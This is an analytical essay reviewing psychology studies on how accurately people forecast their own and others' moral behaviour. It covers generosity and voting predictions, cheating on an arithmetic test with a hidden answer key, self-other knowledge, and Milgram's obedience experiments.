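In the best-known test of how people respond to the stakes, Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in "lost" wallets in many countries and counted how many came back. People more often returned wallets that held more money. According to Martuza, members of the public who predicted the results overestimated returns for wallets with little or no money and underestimated them for wallets with more, so actual returns must have risen faster with the amount of money than the forecasts did. Economists also overestimated returns for wallets with no money and with some money.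 Martuza points out that, unlike his own participants, these forecasters had never faced the situation themselves and may have pictured it wrongly.

For some choices, people's forecasts of others are only slightly off. Simão and Mata (2023), in *Self-other differences in social mindfulness*, asked 77 undergraduates to imagine taking one of three objects, such as two green apples and a red one, before a stranger chose from the other two. Taking the red apple would leave the stranger no real choice. Participants chose the unique object 59.4 percent of the time and predicted that others would do so 63.6 percent of the time. The 4-point difference was barely statistically significant, and because the choices were imaginary, it again compares forecasts of others with self-forecasts.

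### One student or all students

All of these errors depend partly on how the researcher words the question. Yale students rated one random student's honesty higher than students' honesty in general (62 percent against 48). Nobody measured how many students were honest, so the study can't show which wording gives the more accurate forecast.

Critcher and Dunning explain the gap by starting from the common assumption that people are basically selfish unless something holds them back. Conscience can hold them back, as when a shopper returns to pay for a candy bar that the cashier forgot to scan. So can social pressure, as when a shopper leaves a candy bar on the shelf instead of stealing it, for fear that someone is watching. Critcher and Dunning argue that people think mostly about conscience when they picture a single person, and mostly about norms and pressure when they picture a crowd.

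In a pretest, 186 Cornell students rated what drives good and bad conduct on a scale from 1 (social forces) to 7 (conscience). They placed kind acts at 4.57 and avoiding selfish acts at 4.02, almost exactly the midpoint. If conscience matters more for kind acts, asking about an individual should raise forecasts of kindness but barely change forecasts of selfishness. This explanation depends on the gap between the two ratings, which is fairly small.

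Critcher and Dunning considered four other explanations:

- Denominator neglect: people may pay too much attention to large counts, so that 2,534 students out of 5,275 feels like more than 48 percent. A guess about a population would then feel larger than the same guess about one person, and people would compensate by giving the individual a higher number for any act, good or bad.
- Accessible angels: asked about one student, people may think of an unusually good one.
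- Person positivity: people may simply like individuals better than the groups they belong to.
- Projection: people may attribute their own (flattering) self-image to an individual more than to a crowd.

In a test of denominator neglect, 126 students read that participants in another study had to write an essay in favor of cutting services for students with special needs. Some read a description of writing the essay as helping the experimenter, and others read a description of refusing as standing up for what is right. The students estimated that an individual had a 49 percent chance of making the choice described as moral, but that only 39 percent of participants would make it. Denominator neglect would produce a higher estimate for the individual whether the act was good or bad, and the results didn't show that.

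A study with 307 students tested whether people forecast more kindness from an individual than from a group because they are thinking of angels or because they just like individuals better (person positivity). The forecasts covered five kind acts and five selfish ones, which other students had picked as typical. Forecasts for the kind acts averaged 36 percent for an individual and 28 percent for the student body, and the difference was significant for all five. For giving up a bus seat to an elderly person, for example, the forecasts were 41 percent for an individual and 29 percent for the student body. If either explanation were right, people should also have expected an individual to do fewer selfish things. But forecasts for the selfish acts averaged 26 percent for the individual and 23 percent for the student body, a difference that could be due to chance.

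The individual got the higher number for all ten acts, including the selfish ones, which is roughly what denominator neglect predicts. The evidence against that explanation therefore comes from the essay study, where the result was only just significant, and from the later experiments.

To test for projection, the researchers asked 220 students which of the ten acts they would probably do themselves, to see whether the students relied on their own answers more when judging an individual. They also varied the restraints directly by changing how much an act seemed to involve conscience and whether others could see it. They conclude that their evidence consistently supports their explanation and none of the four alternatives.

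The size of the question's effect on peer forecasts matters more for their accuracy than its cause. Changing the question moved forecasts of kind acts by about 8 points and of academic honesty by 14. The peer forecasts in the cooperation game and the voting study were off by only 3 and 6 points. An 8-point rise would increase those errors to 11 and 14 points, and an 8-point drop would make both forecasts too cynical. The claim that people predict their peers fairly accurately, when it rests on errors this small, therefore depends partly on how the question was asked.

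Wording is much less likely to account for the larger errors. Even a 14-point shift would leave the dictator-game forecasts 28 points too cynical. The effect of wording also seems weak for questions about cheating. Critcher and Dunning's students gave almost the same answer for copying in an exam whether they judged an individual (25.2 percent) or everyone (24.6 percent), although the question about academic honesty had produced the 14-point gap. The die-roll forecasts concerned cheating, so asking about a single player would probably not have changed them much. The people in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's videos were individuals, and viewers still trusted them too little.

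### Too kind, about right or too cynical

The table restates the main results as forecasts of good conduct, so that a negative bias means people were too cynical.

| Task | Forecast for others | Actual | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving, cooperating and voting (four studies) | 37–67% | 31–61% | +3 to +13 |
| Leaving a stranger a choice of object | 36% | 41% (imagined) | −4 |
| Reporting a die roll honestly | 51% | 75% | −24 |
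| Reporting a die roll honestly, forecast by managers | 45% | 70% | −25 |
| Choosing an even split over a selfish one | 36% | 78% | −42 |

People overestimate how often others behave well when good conduct is fairly rare, and underestimate it when good conduct is common. In the lost-wallet study, they overestimated returns at low stakes, where fewer wallets came back, and underestimated them at high stakes. Forecasters also overestimated good conduct in Stanley Milgram's experiment, expecting almost nobody to obey an order to give dangerous electric shocks when most participants did.

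People may have a rough idea of how decent others are and not adjust it enough from one situation to the next. Some of the pattern would also appear without any psychological cause, because imperfect forecasts tend to be too high where the true rate is low and too low where it is high. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because both Milgram's forecasters and the dictator-game players made forecasts far past the middle, in opposite directions.

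The kind of act may matter too. In the charity and voting studies, people had to do something extra, either make a purchase or go to the polls, while in the die game they only had to refrain from lying. That would explain why people overestimate others' charity and underestimate their honesty, but not why they overestimate what others will donate from $5 and underestimate how many will choose an even split. The difference between those two might be how much the recipient gains relative to what the giver gives up. A charity receives only what the donor gives up, while the even split cost the divider 100 units and gave the other player 400. Most people chose the even split, but few expected others to.

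In the cheating and sharing experiments with real money, researchers didn't ask people to forecast their own behavior, so the results can't show whether people predict others better than themselves. The evidence that they do comes from tasks in which good conduct was fairly uncommon and people expected too much of everyone. If people are also too cynical about themselves when honesty is at stake, their forecasts of others could be less accurate than their forecasts of themselves.

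## Whether people know better than others what they in particular will do

A student who overestimates her own generosity may still know better than anyone else whether she will give. When 83 percent of students predict that they will buy a daffodil and 43 percent do, all the buyers could be among those who said they would. Too many students would have predicted that they would buy, but their predictions would still help identify the buyers.

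Dunning raises this objection to his own work and calls it plausible. To test it, researchers calculate how strongly people's forecasts about themselves correlate with what they did, then do the same for someone else's forecasts about the same people. The second forecaster has to judge each person separately, since a single guess about the whole group can't distinguish buyers from non-buyers.

Self-forecasts can fail in the same way. Before the 1984 election, Greenwald and colleagues asked 32 students whether they would vote. All 32 said they would, so no one could tell from their answers which ones would stay home.

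### Five facts about a voter

Epley and Dunning addressed this objection in their 2006 paper, *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction: Enhanced Discrimination but Exacerbated Bias*. Self-knowledge made forecasts better at distinguishing people who would act from those who wouldn't, but it also moved the average forecast further from the actual rate. The acts they studied probably included voting, where students' forecasts exceeded actual turnout by 29 percentage points, and staying in a romantic relationship.

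Self-knowledge can plausibly both help distinguish who will act from who won't and raise everyone's forecast. A student predicting her own vote knows how much she cares about the election. Students differ in this, so it helps to rank them by how likely they are to vote. She also knows that she intends to vote. Nearly all her classmates intend to vote too, so their intentions raise everyone's forecast but do little to distinguish voters from non-voters.

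In one voting study that Dunning reports, students' forecasts of their own behavior correlated 0.51 with whether they voted. Peers who had five pieces of information about a student's view of the election predicted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48. If 61 percent of a class votes and the forecasts divide the class into a likelier half and a less likely half, a correlation of 0.51 means that 86 percent of the likelier half votes, compared with 36 percent of the other half. At 0.48, the figures are 84 and 38 percent.

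The difference could easily be due to chance. If the correlations came from two separate groups, each group would need almost 5,000 people for a gap of 0.03 to be statistically significant. Both sets of forecasts apparently concerned the same voters, which lowers the number needed, but it is probably still more than a thousand.

Dunning concludes that the objection fails, because peers do at least as well overall as people predicting themselves. This conclusion and the advantage for self-knowledge in the 2006 subtitle can both be right, depending on what the peer knows. A stranger who knows nothing about a student can only guess the class average, which cannot distinguish one student from another. The student does much better than that, but a peer who knows five facts about the student does nearly as well.

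The facts presumably came from the voters themselves, so the peers based their predictions on the voters' own reports. The study is good evidence that a student has little to add to a prediction of what she will do once she has answered five questions about herself, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider knows her as well as she does.

A yes-or-no question can't have produced the 0.51 correlation in the class where 90 percent of students said they would vote and 61 percent did. In a class of 100, the correlation would be highest if all 10 students who said no stayed home, along with 29 who said yes, and even then it would be only about 0.42. Either the students in Dunning's class also rated how likely they were to vote, or the 0.51 comes from another of his voting studies. If they did rate their chances, the average rating would show how much of the 29-point error remains after accounting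 for Manski's argument, but Dunning reports only the share who said they would vote.

The peers expected 67 percent to vote, and yes-or-no forecasts with that total could reach a correlation of up to 0.88. When people can only answer yes or no, optimism makes the ranking less accurate as well as the average, because almost everyone gives the same answer.

### When a roommate is the better judge

People who know someone well can sometimes predict that person's future more accurately than the person does. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked university students, their roommates and their parents to rate the student's romantic relationship and predict how long it would last. According to the American Psychological Association's press release *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997), the two studies covered 74 students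 who had been dating someone for at least six months. MacDonald and Ross checked which couples were still together after six months and again a year later.

Roommates made the best forecasts, followed by parents. The students did worst, although they were the most confident. They were also the most optimistic and concentrated on the strengths of the relationship.

But MacDonald and Ross also found that the students' ratings of the relationship's quality were better than the other groups' ratings at predicting which couples would still be together at one year. A student in a shaky romance presumably rated it lower than a student in a solid one did, and still forecast that it would last. The students had the information they needed to rank the couples, but they didn't use it in their forecasts.

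Something similar happened with the voters. They were a good source of facts about themselves, but someone else could draw a conclusion from those facts at least as well as they could.

The sample was small, and a romance is an odd test of self-knowledge because either partner can end it. A student can be right about her own devotion and still be wrong about whether the relationship will last. A breakup is also not a moral failure, so the result is only indirect evidence about predictions of moral behavior.

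*Strangers to ourselves?* (Dunning, 2006) adds two examples from work. Peers' ratings of junior doctors strongly predicted who would do well on a surgical skills exam, while the doctors' own ratings did not. Among naval officers, peers' ratings of leadership predicted early promotion better than self-ratings did. The naval result is weaker evidence than it seems, since the superiors who decide on promotions may share the peers' opinions. The exam is a fairer test, but it measures competence rather than moral behavior.

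### Inner states and visible conduct

The psychologist Simine Vazire has proposed a general model of when people know themselves better than others do. She describes this self-other knowledge asymmetry model in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge*, an essay for the National Humanities Center.

The model predicts that people are better judges of their own inner states, such as how anxious or optimistic they are, while those who know them well are better judges of their overt behavior, such as how funny or assertive they are. Friends and family should also be better judges of very desirable or undesirable traits, including intelligence, creativity and attractiveness, because people have too much at stake to judge these neutrally in themselves.

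Vazire tested the model by comparing self-ratings and friends' ratings with performance in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, she had people give a speech to a stern experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for nervous movements in videos of the speeches. Self-ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, and friends' ratings were more accurate for intelligence and creativity. The two did not differ in accuracy for assertiveness and talkativeness. Vazire considers these results consistent with her model, though she had predicted a difference for overt behavior.

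Friends and family rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. Yet the people they praised most scored highest on the objective measures of these desirable traits, which wasn't true of the people who praised themselves most. Friends and family were more biased than the participants, but better at distinguishing people who had more of these traits from people who had less. Epley and Dunning had found the same combination in people's forecasts about themselves.

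Later evidence on the model is mixed. Hofer, Langmann and colleagues (2022) tested the abilities of 175 young adults and collected estimates from the participants, people who knew them and strangers who had met them on a three-minute speed date. Participants judged most of their own abilities more accurately than the others did. The exceptions were verbal intelligence, which only the people who knew them could estimate, and spatial intelligence, which only the strangers could. If self-regard distorts self-judgment, people should be worst at judging the abilities that matter most to their self-worth, but the differences in accuracy didn't follow that pattern.

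Other results favor Vazire. *Unique Predictive Power of Other-Rated Personality* compared ratings of 186 German adolescents with their life outcomes by age 29, including education, income and moral transgressions. Adding ratings by parents and friends improved on predictions from self-ratings alone, especially for visible and evaluative traits. This improvement is notable because the participants reported their own outcomes, which should have favored the self-ratings.

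### Where moral conduct falls

On Vazire's account, other people should be better judges of much moral conduct than the person acting, because acts like giving up a seat are visible and few traits are more desirable than being a good person. But guilt and temptation are inner states, and some conduct is hidden too, such as lying about a die roll. The prediction is therefore clearest for kind or unkind acts done in front of others.

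In *Self- and Other-Knowledge of Everyday Moral Behaviors*, Bollich (2016) asked 216 undergraduates about their own everyday moral behavior and collected confidential reports on them from 982 peers. The students also wore a small audio recorder for several days, and research assistants coded the recordings for acts such as expressing gratitude or sympathy. The students' and peers' reports agreed moderately well, but neither matched the recordings well.

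Neither side was more accurate, but the recordings may be too sparse to settle the matter. Tenney, Vazire and Mehl (2013) used the same kind of device in *This Examined Life* and recorded 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, or 4 percent of the time. If Bollich used similar settings, a student who thanked people ten times a day would be recorded doing so only once or twice in four days. Chance would then determine much of the ranking, and even a perfect judge of character would seem inaccurate. A microphone also misses silent acts, such as leaving a tip.

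Vazire and her colleague Matthias Mehl used the recorder to study more ordinary behavior, and found that people judged their own behavior about as accurately overall as those close to them did. Other people were better at judging how often a student attended class, but students were better at judging how often they themselves argued, which may be closer to moral conduct.

In studies without recordings, neither self-reports nor other people's reports are clearly more accurate either. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs of people who knew each other well agreed fairly closely about each other's honesty and proneness to guilt. Both may have been right, or friends may tend to believe what people say about themselves. In *Self-Other Agreement and Criterion-Related Validity of Moral Pride and Hubris*, people's own reports of moral pride predicted how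 much they helped others, even when other people reported the helping. Self-reports predicted some outcomes better, and other people's reports predicted the rest better.

Batson's coin experiments suggest a further limit on self-reports. The students' view of themselves as caring helped predict who would try to look fair, but not who would be fair.

Overall, there is only weak evidence that outsiders rank people's moral conduct better than people rank their own. Results from other areas can't make up for this, because self-knowledge may differ between areas. In a structured survey for the Max Planck Institute's *How Well Do People Know Themselves* (2026), designed to find where experts agree, 17 psychologists concluded that people can know themselves well in one domain and badly in another, and that some areas lack evidence.

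### Right about rank, wrong about level

People's predictions of their own behavior can indicate who is more likely to act, even when those predictions are a poor guide to how many will. For example, the treasurer of a charity collection could subtract the usual overestimate from each person's prediction, which would correct the average without changing the ranking.

The correction works well only if everyone overestimates themselves by a similar amount, and research on ability suggests that they may not. Dunning describes debate teams that did badly at a tournament, winning less than a quarter of their matches while thinking they were winning nearly 60 percent. If the least generous people likewise overestimate themselves the most, their forecasts will look much like those of generous people, and no single adjustment will distinguish the two groups. Such uneven overestimation may partly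 explain why self-ratings of ability correlate only about 0.29 with performance on average.

Forecasts of voting did better than that among Dunning's students. The reverse was true in the much larger surveys of the electorate, where the overall level was nearly right but the individual forecasts were poor. Whether self-forecasts show who is more likely to act therefore needs checking in each setting.

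Self-forecasts are probably informative partly because people remember their past behavior. Osberg and Shrauger (1986), in *Self-Prediction*, found that it helps people to attend to their personal base rate, meaning how often they have done the same thing before. If a student gave at the last three collections, both she and a roommate who saw her give have good reason to expect her to give at the next one.

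## Honesty: when people behave better than they forecast

Past conduct helps people forecast a choice they have faced before, such as whether to give to a yearly collection. But few have taken a test where the computer offers them the answers and nobody seems to be watching. When researchers create that situation, people cheat much less than they expect to.

### A test with a faulty computer

For *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* (2011), Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould attached sensors to 67 students at the University of Toronto and recorded their heartbeat, breathing and sweat at rest for 30 seconds. The screen then displayed a message that the recording had stopped. The experimenter asked each student to take part in a second, supposedly unrelated study and said it would be easier to leave the sensors on until the end. The recording actually continued, and the second study was the real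 experiment.

The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. The acting group had to solve 15 simple but tedious arithmetic problems, each adding and subtracting about ten numbers, and earned $5 for getting at least ten right. The researchers told them that a software glitch would show the answer if they pressed the space bar, and the students believed that nobody could tell whether they had pressed it. The forecasting group saw the same problems one at a time and said whether they would reveal each answer. A control group solved the problems with no way to cheat.

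Students who took the test revealed 0.96 answers on average, cheating on 6 percent of the problems. Forecasters said they would reveal 4.82, or 32 percent. The self-forecast for honest conduct was therefore 68 percent, against a base rate of 94 percent, a forecast bias of −26 points.

Probably few forecasters predicted a number close to the average of 4.82. Their predictions varied so much (a standard deviation of 5.32) that at least one forecaster must have predicted cheating on more than ten problems. The acting group varied much less, and nobody in it can have cheated on as many as ten. Many forecasters may have correctly predicted little or no cheating, and most of the error may have come from a few who expected to cheat often.

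Manski's argument about yes-or-no questions could explain some of the gaps in the generosity studies, but not this one. By his formula, saying yes on 32 percent of the problems would imply cheating on at least 16 percent, but people cheated on only 6 percent. In a pilot study with about 127 people, Teper and colleagues also asked forecasters for a single number for the whole test, and the gap was about as large.

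The main comparison involved only 39 people, so the effect, reported as 0.98 standard deviations, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. According to a footnote, the result stayed significant after the researchers excluded people with faulty recordings, but the test statistic printed there is 1.84, which is not significant. Dropping two of the 39 people could hardly lower the statistic from 10.43 in the main analysis to 1.84, so the footnote's figure is probably a misprint.

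### The same test with thousands of people

Bø and Sjåstad repeated the test online as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before they collected the data. According to Urban, their first experiment recruited 1,839 people from the general population of Canada, and predicted cheating exceeded actual cheating by 0.69 standard deviations. In the second, with 1,381 Americans, the gap was 0.72. Both gaps are smaller than the original 0.98, as often happens when researchers repeat a small study with a large sample, but they are well within the plausible range of the original estimate. I see little reason left to doubt the result for this particular test.

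Inattention could explain part of the gap between forecasts and behavior. A forecaster who clicks at random will say yes to about half of the problems, while an inattentive test-taker presses nothing and looks honest. But about 59 percent of the Toronto forecasters would have had to answer at random to produce the whole gap, which is hard to believe of students sitting in a laboratory with an experimenter nearby.

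Test-takers may also have had less need to cheat than forecasters imagined. The forecasters looked at long strings of numbers without solving any, and some may have assumed that they would need help. Someone who works through the first few problems finds them easy. Only ten correct answers counted toward the $5, so a competent student could skip five problems and still earn it.

### A game without the error

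In the first experiment, the error disappeared in a task called the mind game. In a mind game, such as the die-roll game, people can gain by lying, but no one can detect whether any individual lied (*Making a promise increases the moral cost of lying*, NHH, 2025).

Predicted and actual cheating in the mind game differed by φ = 0.03, where φ is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. With two groups of equal size, that means a difference of at most 3 percentage points. Because of chance, the true difference could be a few points larger, but not as large as the 26 points in Toronto.

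The two tasks differ in several ways, any of which might matter:

- **What cheating takes.** On the arithmetic test, a person cheats by pressing a key and stays honest by leaving it alone. In the mind game, a player must report something either way, and a lie takes no more effort than the truth.
- **The chance of exposure.** A computer can record a keypress. The Toronto students thought theirs couldn't, but it did, which is how the researchers counted the cheating. A student wired to a machine might well have had doubts. No machine can record which number someone thought of.
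- **The number of chances to cheat.** A forecaster can predict cheating on all 15 problems and raise the average considerably. In a game played once, each person can add only one lie.
- **What honesty costs.** A student can earn the $5 honestly by doing the arithmetic. In the mind game, an honest player can only hope to be lucky.

These differences all changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them removed the error. The size of the reward may also matter. In *Why we might be more moral than we think*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2012) suggest that with $100 at stake instead of $5, people might underestimate how much they would cheat, but they didn't test this.

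### Expecting still worse of other people

In both of Bø and Sjåstad's experiments, participants predicted that other people would cheat much more than they would. On the arithmetic test, they predicted that they would cheat more than people actually did, and that others would cheat even more. NHH's *About time* (2025), which summarizes Bø's doctoral thesis, confirms that participants overestimated others' cheating. Martuza and colleagues found the same pessimism about others with the die-roll game.

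People therefore still showed the holier-than-thou effect, expecting to behave better than their peers, although their forecasts for both themselves and their peers were too pessimistic. But their self-forecasts were more accurate, which is the opposite of what Epley and Dunning found with daffodil purchases and donations.

As in the invented class of students, the peer forecast is closer when the actual rate is below the midpoint of the two forecasts, and the self-forecast is closer when it is above. The actual rate was below the midpoint in all four generosity and voting studies. For the daffodils, for example, the midpoint was 69.5 percent and the actual rate was 43 percent. On the arithmetic test, the actual rate was above both forecasts, so the self-forecast was closer.

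People can predict their peers more accurately than themselves without knowing much about their peers. If they always rate themselves above others, their forecasts for peers will be more accurate where good conduct is rarer than they expect, and less accurate where it is more common. Whether people predict others better than themselves therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers choose. Better prediction of others also can't be a general rule about moral conduct if honesty counts as moral conduct.

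On the arithmetic test, people were wrong about both themselves and others, so the results don't support the idea that people are simply too cynical about others and right about themselves. In the mind game, however, the average self-forecast was about right. If participants were as cynical about others there as in the rest of the experiment, they were wrong only about other people.

### Does unease keep people honest?

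Teper and colleagues attribute their result to emotion, arguing that a real chance to cheat stirs stronger feelings than an imagined one. If guilt or nervousness holds people back, someone who forecasts calmly will underestimate how much those feelings will restrain them. The idea builds on earlier research on the "hot-cold empathy gap", people's tendency to underestimate, when calm, how much emotion will affect their behavior.

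The hidden recording tested this explanation. It covered the first two minutes of the task, and the table shows the average change from each student's resting level.

| Measure | Acting | Forecasting | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the heart pumps, in milliseconds (a bigger drop means a stronger beat) | −9.5 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Variation of the heart rate with breathing | +0.36 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
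| Number of small bursts of sweat on the palm | +2.33 | +0.20 | +1.26 |

The control group did the same arithmetic, and its two heart readings were almost identical to the forecasters', so the arithmetic doesn't explain why the acting group's hearts responded more strongly. The sweat measure is less clear, because the control group fell between the other two groups and didn't differ significantly from either. In their 2012 article for trial consultants, Teper and colleagues left out this exception and described the acting group as more aroused than the control group on all three measures.

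Students with stronger reactions cheated less, or predicted less cheating, with correlations of −0.59 for sweat and −0.44 for the breathing-related measure. In a statistical model, these two measures together accounted for a significant part of the gap between forecast and behavior, but the strength of the heartbeat did not.

The model is weak evidence for three reasons. First, the estimated contribution of the two measures ranges from 0.45 to 11.89 problems, although the whole gap was only about 4. Second, the correlations pool the students who took the test with those who forecast. The forecasters were calmer and predicted more cheating, so calm and cheating would go together in the pooled data even if they were unrelated within each group. Third, the only measure that made a significant contribution by itself was the variation of heart rate with breathing. It reflects the branch of the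 nervous system that slows the heart, so a rise in it is hard to interpret as unease. The researchers had expected it to rise because earlier work linked this measure to cooperative behavior.

### Changing what forecasters feel

To test whether emotion causes the gap, researchers have to change what people feel. *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts* (Teper, Tullett and colleagues, 2015) reports three studies. In one, forecasters who blamed their arousal on an unrelated cause predicted more cheating. The logic is that someone who attributes a racing heart to strong coffee won't take it as a sign that cheating would feel wrong. In another, people who were generally more aware of their emotions predicted less cheating.

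Teper also reports that forecasters predicted behavior more accurately when the researchers made them believe their hearts were beating fast. This is better evidence than the bodily measures because the researchers controlled what people believed about their bodies. But the forecasts of cheating were already far too high, so anything that made people more cautious would have made the forecasts more accurate, even without giving people a more realistic idea of how cheating feels. The result on emotional awareness is only a correlation, and emotionally aware people may cheat less as well as predict less cheating.

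Hearing a false heartbeat can also change how people behave. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Jun Gu and colleagues asked 86 students to try out heart-monitoring equipment. Through headphones, the students heard what they thought was their own heart, beating at either 60 or 96 beats a minute. Those who heard the fast heartbeat were less likely to lie for more money and more likely to volunteer for a good cause. If a racing heart makes people behave better, those who don't expect one will underestimate how well they will behave.

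The emotion account fits less well with research on how people predict their feelings. That research usually finds that people overestimate their feelings, for instance by expecting a lottery win to make them happier than it would, whereas the emotion account depends on people underestimating them. Teper acknowledges the conflict and suggests that people sometimes underestimate how intense a situation will be, but the account would be stronger if those situations were specified.

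The mind game also poses a problem for the guilt explanation. Lying there is still lying, so if guilt restrained people on the arithmetic test, it should have restrained them in the mind game too, and forecasters should again have underestimated people's honesty, but they didn't. The explanation could still hold if the feeling is mostly fear of being caught, which the mind game removes. In the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Are We More—or Less—Moral Than We Think?*, Teper herself speaks of nervousness or fear about cheating. On that reading, the forecasters misjudged how nervous they would be, and the experiment has little to do with conscience.

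### What makes the error change direction

Teper and colleagues think forecasters leave out emotion, so people can overestimate their morality as well as underestimate it. The direction of the error depends on whether the missing emotion would have helped or hindered good conduct. The excitement of a possible $100 might overwhelm guilt. Almost everyone says they would save a child from a burning car, but the heat and terror might make them freeze.

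If emotion can push people either way, this explanation can fit any result once the result is known. To test it, researchers would have to measure emotion in a new task first, then use it to predict whether people will behave better or worse than they forecast. The explanation also fits some of the generosity studies poorly. A student walking past a daffodil stall presumably feels no strong emotion, yet the overestimate in that study was 40 percentage points. The donation study is a better candidate, since people imagining the choice could easily overlook how reluctant they would feel to part with cash in hand.

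Teper and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that people overestimate themselves when doing the right thing requires action. In their own test, cheating required action. They think strong arousal may make people freeze. Gu's results are a problem for this explanation, because the fast heartbeat made students more willing to volunteer.

A simpler explanation leaves out emotion. Perhaps people just do less than they forecast, good or bad. Forecasters predicted nearly five keypresses and test-takers made one, just as students bought far fewer daffodils than they had predicted. In the mind game, where honest and dishonest players do the same amount, there was no forecasting error. The cooperation game doesn't fit this explanation, because cooperating and betraying take equal effort and the students still overestimated their own cooperation by 23 points, though rounding a probable yes up to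 a yes could explain that.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by reversing the test, so that the answer appears after a few seconds unless the student presses the space bar to block it. Honesty would then require action. If people simply do less than they forecast, they would overestimate their honesty in this version. If unease keeps them from cheating, they should still press the key more often than they expect.

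The error in people's forecasts of their own honesty also depends on how common honesty is, as it does for forecasts of other people. When 94 percent of conduct is honest, a forecast can be at most 6 points too high but up to 94 points too low, so any guesswork will lower the average forecast. People are therefore most likely to underestimate themselves on tasks where nearly everyone behaves well, whatever their reasons.

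Testing larger rewards would be most useful, though their effect is hard to predict. In the lost-wallet study, larger sums made people more honest. But keeping a full wallet hurts its owner, while cheating on an arithmetic test takes money only from a psychology department, so $100 might still tempt students who would return a wallet containing the same amount.

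## Obedience and other social pressure

Nobody asked the Toronto students to cheat on their arithmetic, and they could stay honest by doing nothing. It is harder to do the right thing when an experimenter insists on something wrong, or when objecting would embarrass everyone in the room. Situational pressure means features of a setting, such as an authority, a crowd or embarrassment, that push many people toward the same act. Most people predict that they would resist it, but in most of the experiments that tested this, most people gave in. Predictions about other people, which were close in the cooperation game and the voting study, were also inaccurate here.

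### Milgram's experiment and his polls

The best-known case is the work of the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment with 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant working for Milgram, who posed as another volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

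The teacher read out word pairs and had to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The shocks were fake, apart from a 45-volt sample that each teacher felt on his wrist beforehand. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. Whenever a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

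Twenty-six of the 40 men (65 percent) continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. The average last shock was 405 volts, based on Milgram's count of where each man stopped.

Milgram had also described the experiment in detail to 14 Yale seniors majoring in psychology and asked them to predict what 100 Americans of varied ages and occupations would do. Their guesses for how many would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 and averaged 1.2. He didn't ask these students to predict their own behavior.

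Milgram did ask 110 other people, in polls reported in his 1974 book. They were psychiatrists, college students and middle-class adults who had come to a lecture on obedience, and each privately recorded how they would act. All 110 said they would stop at some point. The five whose reasons Milgram printed said they would stop between 90 and 180 volts, and they mostly cited compassion for the learner or his right to leave.

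Milgram suspected that vanity had influenced these answers, so he also asked people to predict how 100 others would behave. The answers hardly changed. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram recounts that the psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts, 4 percent to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to go to the end. Students, behavioral science faculty and middle-class adults made similar predictions.

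If refusing at some point counts as good conduct, the self-forecast was 100 percent, the peer forecast was about 99 percent and the base rate was 35 percent. The forecast bias was therefore about +65 points for oneself and +64 for others. The peer forecast was closer, but only because it could hardly have been further off. (The psychiatrists were probably forecasting a slightly different version, in which the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts. *The Perils of Obedience* describes that version and gives 25 obedient men out of 40, which makes almost no difference.)

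Manski's argument about rounding doesn't account for the error in these forecasts. Under that argument, even if all 110 people had judged themselves perfectly, at most half of them would obey fully. The observed rate of 65 percent is higher, but it comes from only 40 men, so the margin of error is about 15 points. Later studies provide stronger evidence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Obedience Experiments at 50*, the psychologist Thomas Blass reports that full obedience averaged about 61 percent in American studies and 66 percent elsewhere, with no relation between the rate and the year of the study.

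Observers who watched the experiment through one-way mirrors and knew every detail of the setup still expected less obedience than they saw. Elms (2009), who had been Milgram's research assistant, recalls that the staff competed to predict which participants would obey. They learned to recognize points after which a person would probably continue to the end, but their predictions never became fully accurate. Elms was recalling this 46 years later, but his account is about the ability to tell who would obey from who wouldn't, which Milgram's polls couldn't measure.

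Even after seeing that about 60 percent of the Yale undergraduates in the earliest sessions had obeyed fully, a colleague of Milgram's wrongly predicted that ordinary people would behave quite differently. The colleague told him that undergraduates were unusually aggressive and competitive. Milgram then tested professionals, office workers, industrial workers and unemployed people from New Haven, and they behaved like the undergraduates.

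### What the forecasters got right

In another version of the experiment, the teacher could choose any shock level on every trial, and the experimenter didn't press for higher ones. The average shock was below 60 volts. Of the 40 participants, 38 never went past 150 volts, and only one used the 450-volt switch.

These figures are close to what the psychiatrists predicted for the standard experiment, in which they expected most people to stop by 150 volts and almost nobody to reach the end. The forecasters seem to have understood that people have very little desire to hurt a stranger, but they misjudged what people would do with an experimenter standing over them. This may explain why people's forecasts for themselves and for others were nearly identical, since both left out the experimenter's influence.

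The distress of Milgram's participants is a problem for Teper and colleagues' explanation of the arithmetic test, which is that unease kept students more honest than they expected to be. Milgram's participants showed far more unease than the Toronto students. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter. Most of them obeyed anyway, and in Milgram's later interviews the obedient participants reported slightly more tension than the defiant ones.

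Milgram thought that participants kept obeying partly because they feared seeming arrogant or rude. Breaking off would have meant telling the experimenter, in effect, that he was not fit to run the study. This concern looks trivial next to a man's screams, which may be why people predicting behavior in the experiment don't give it much weight.

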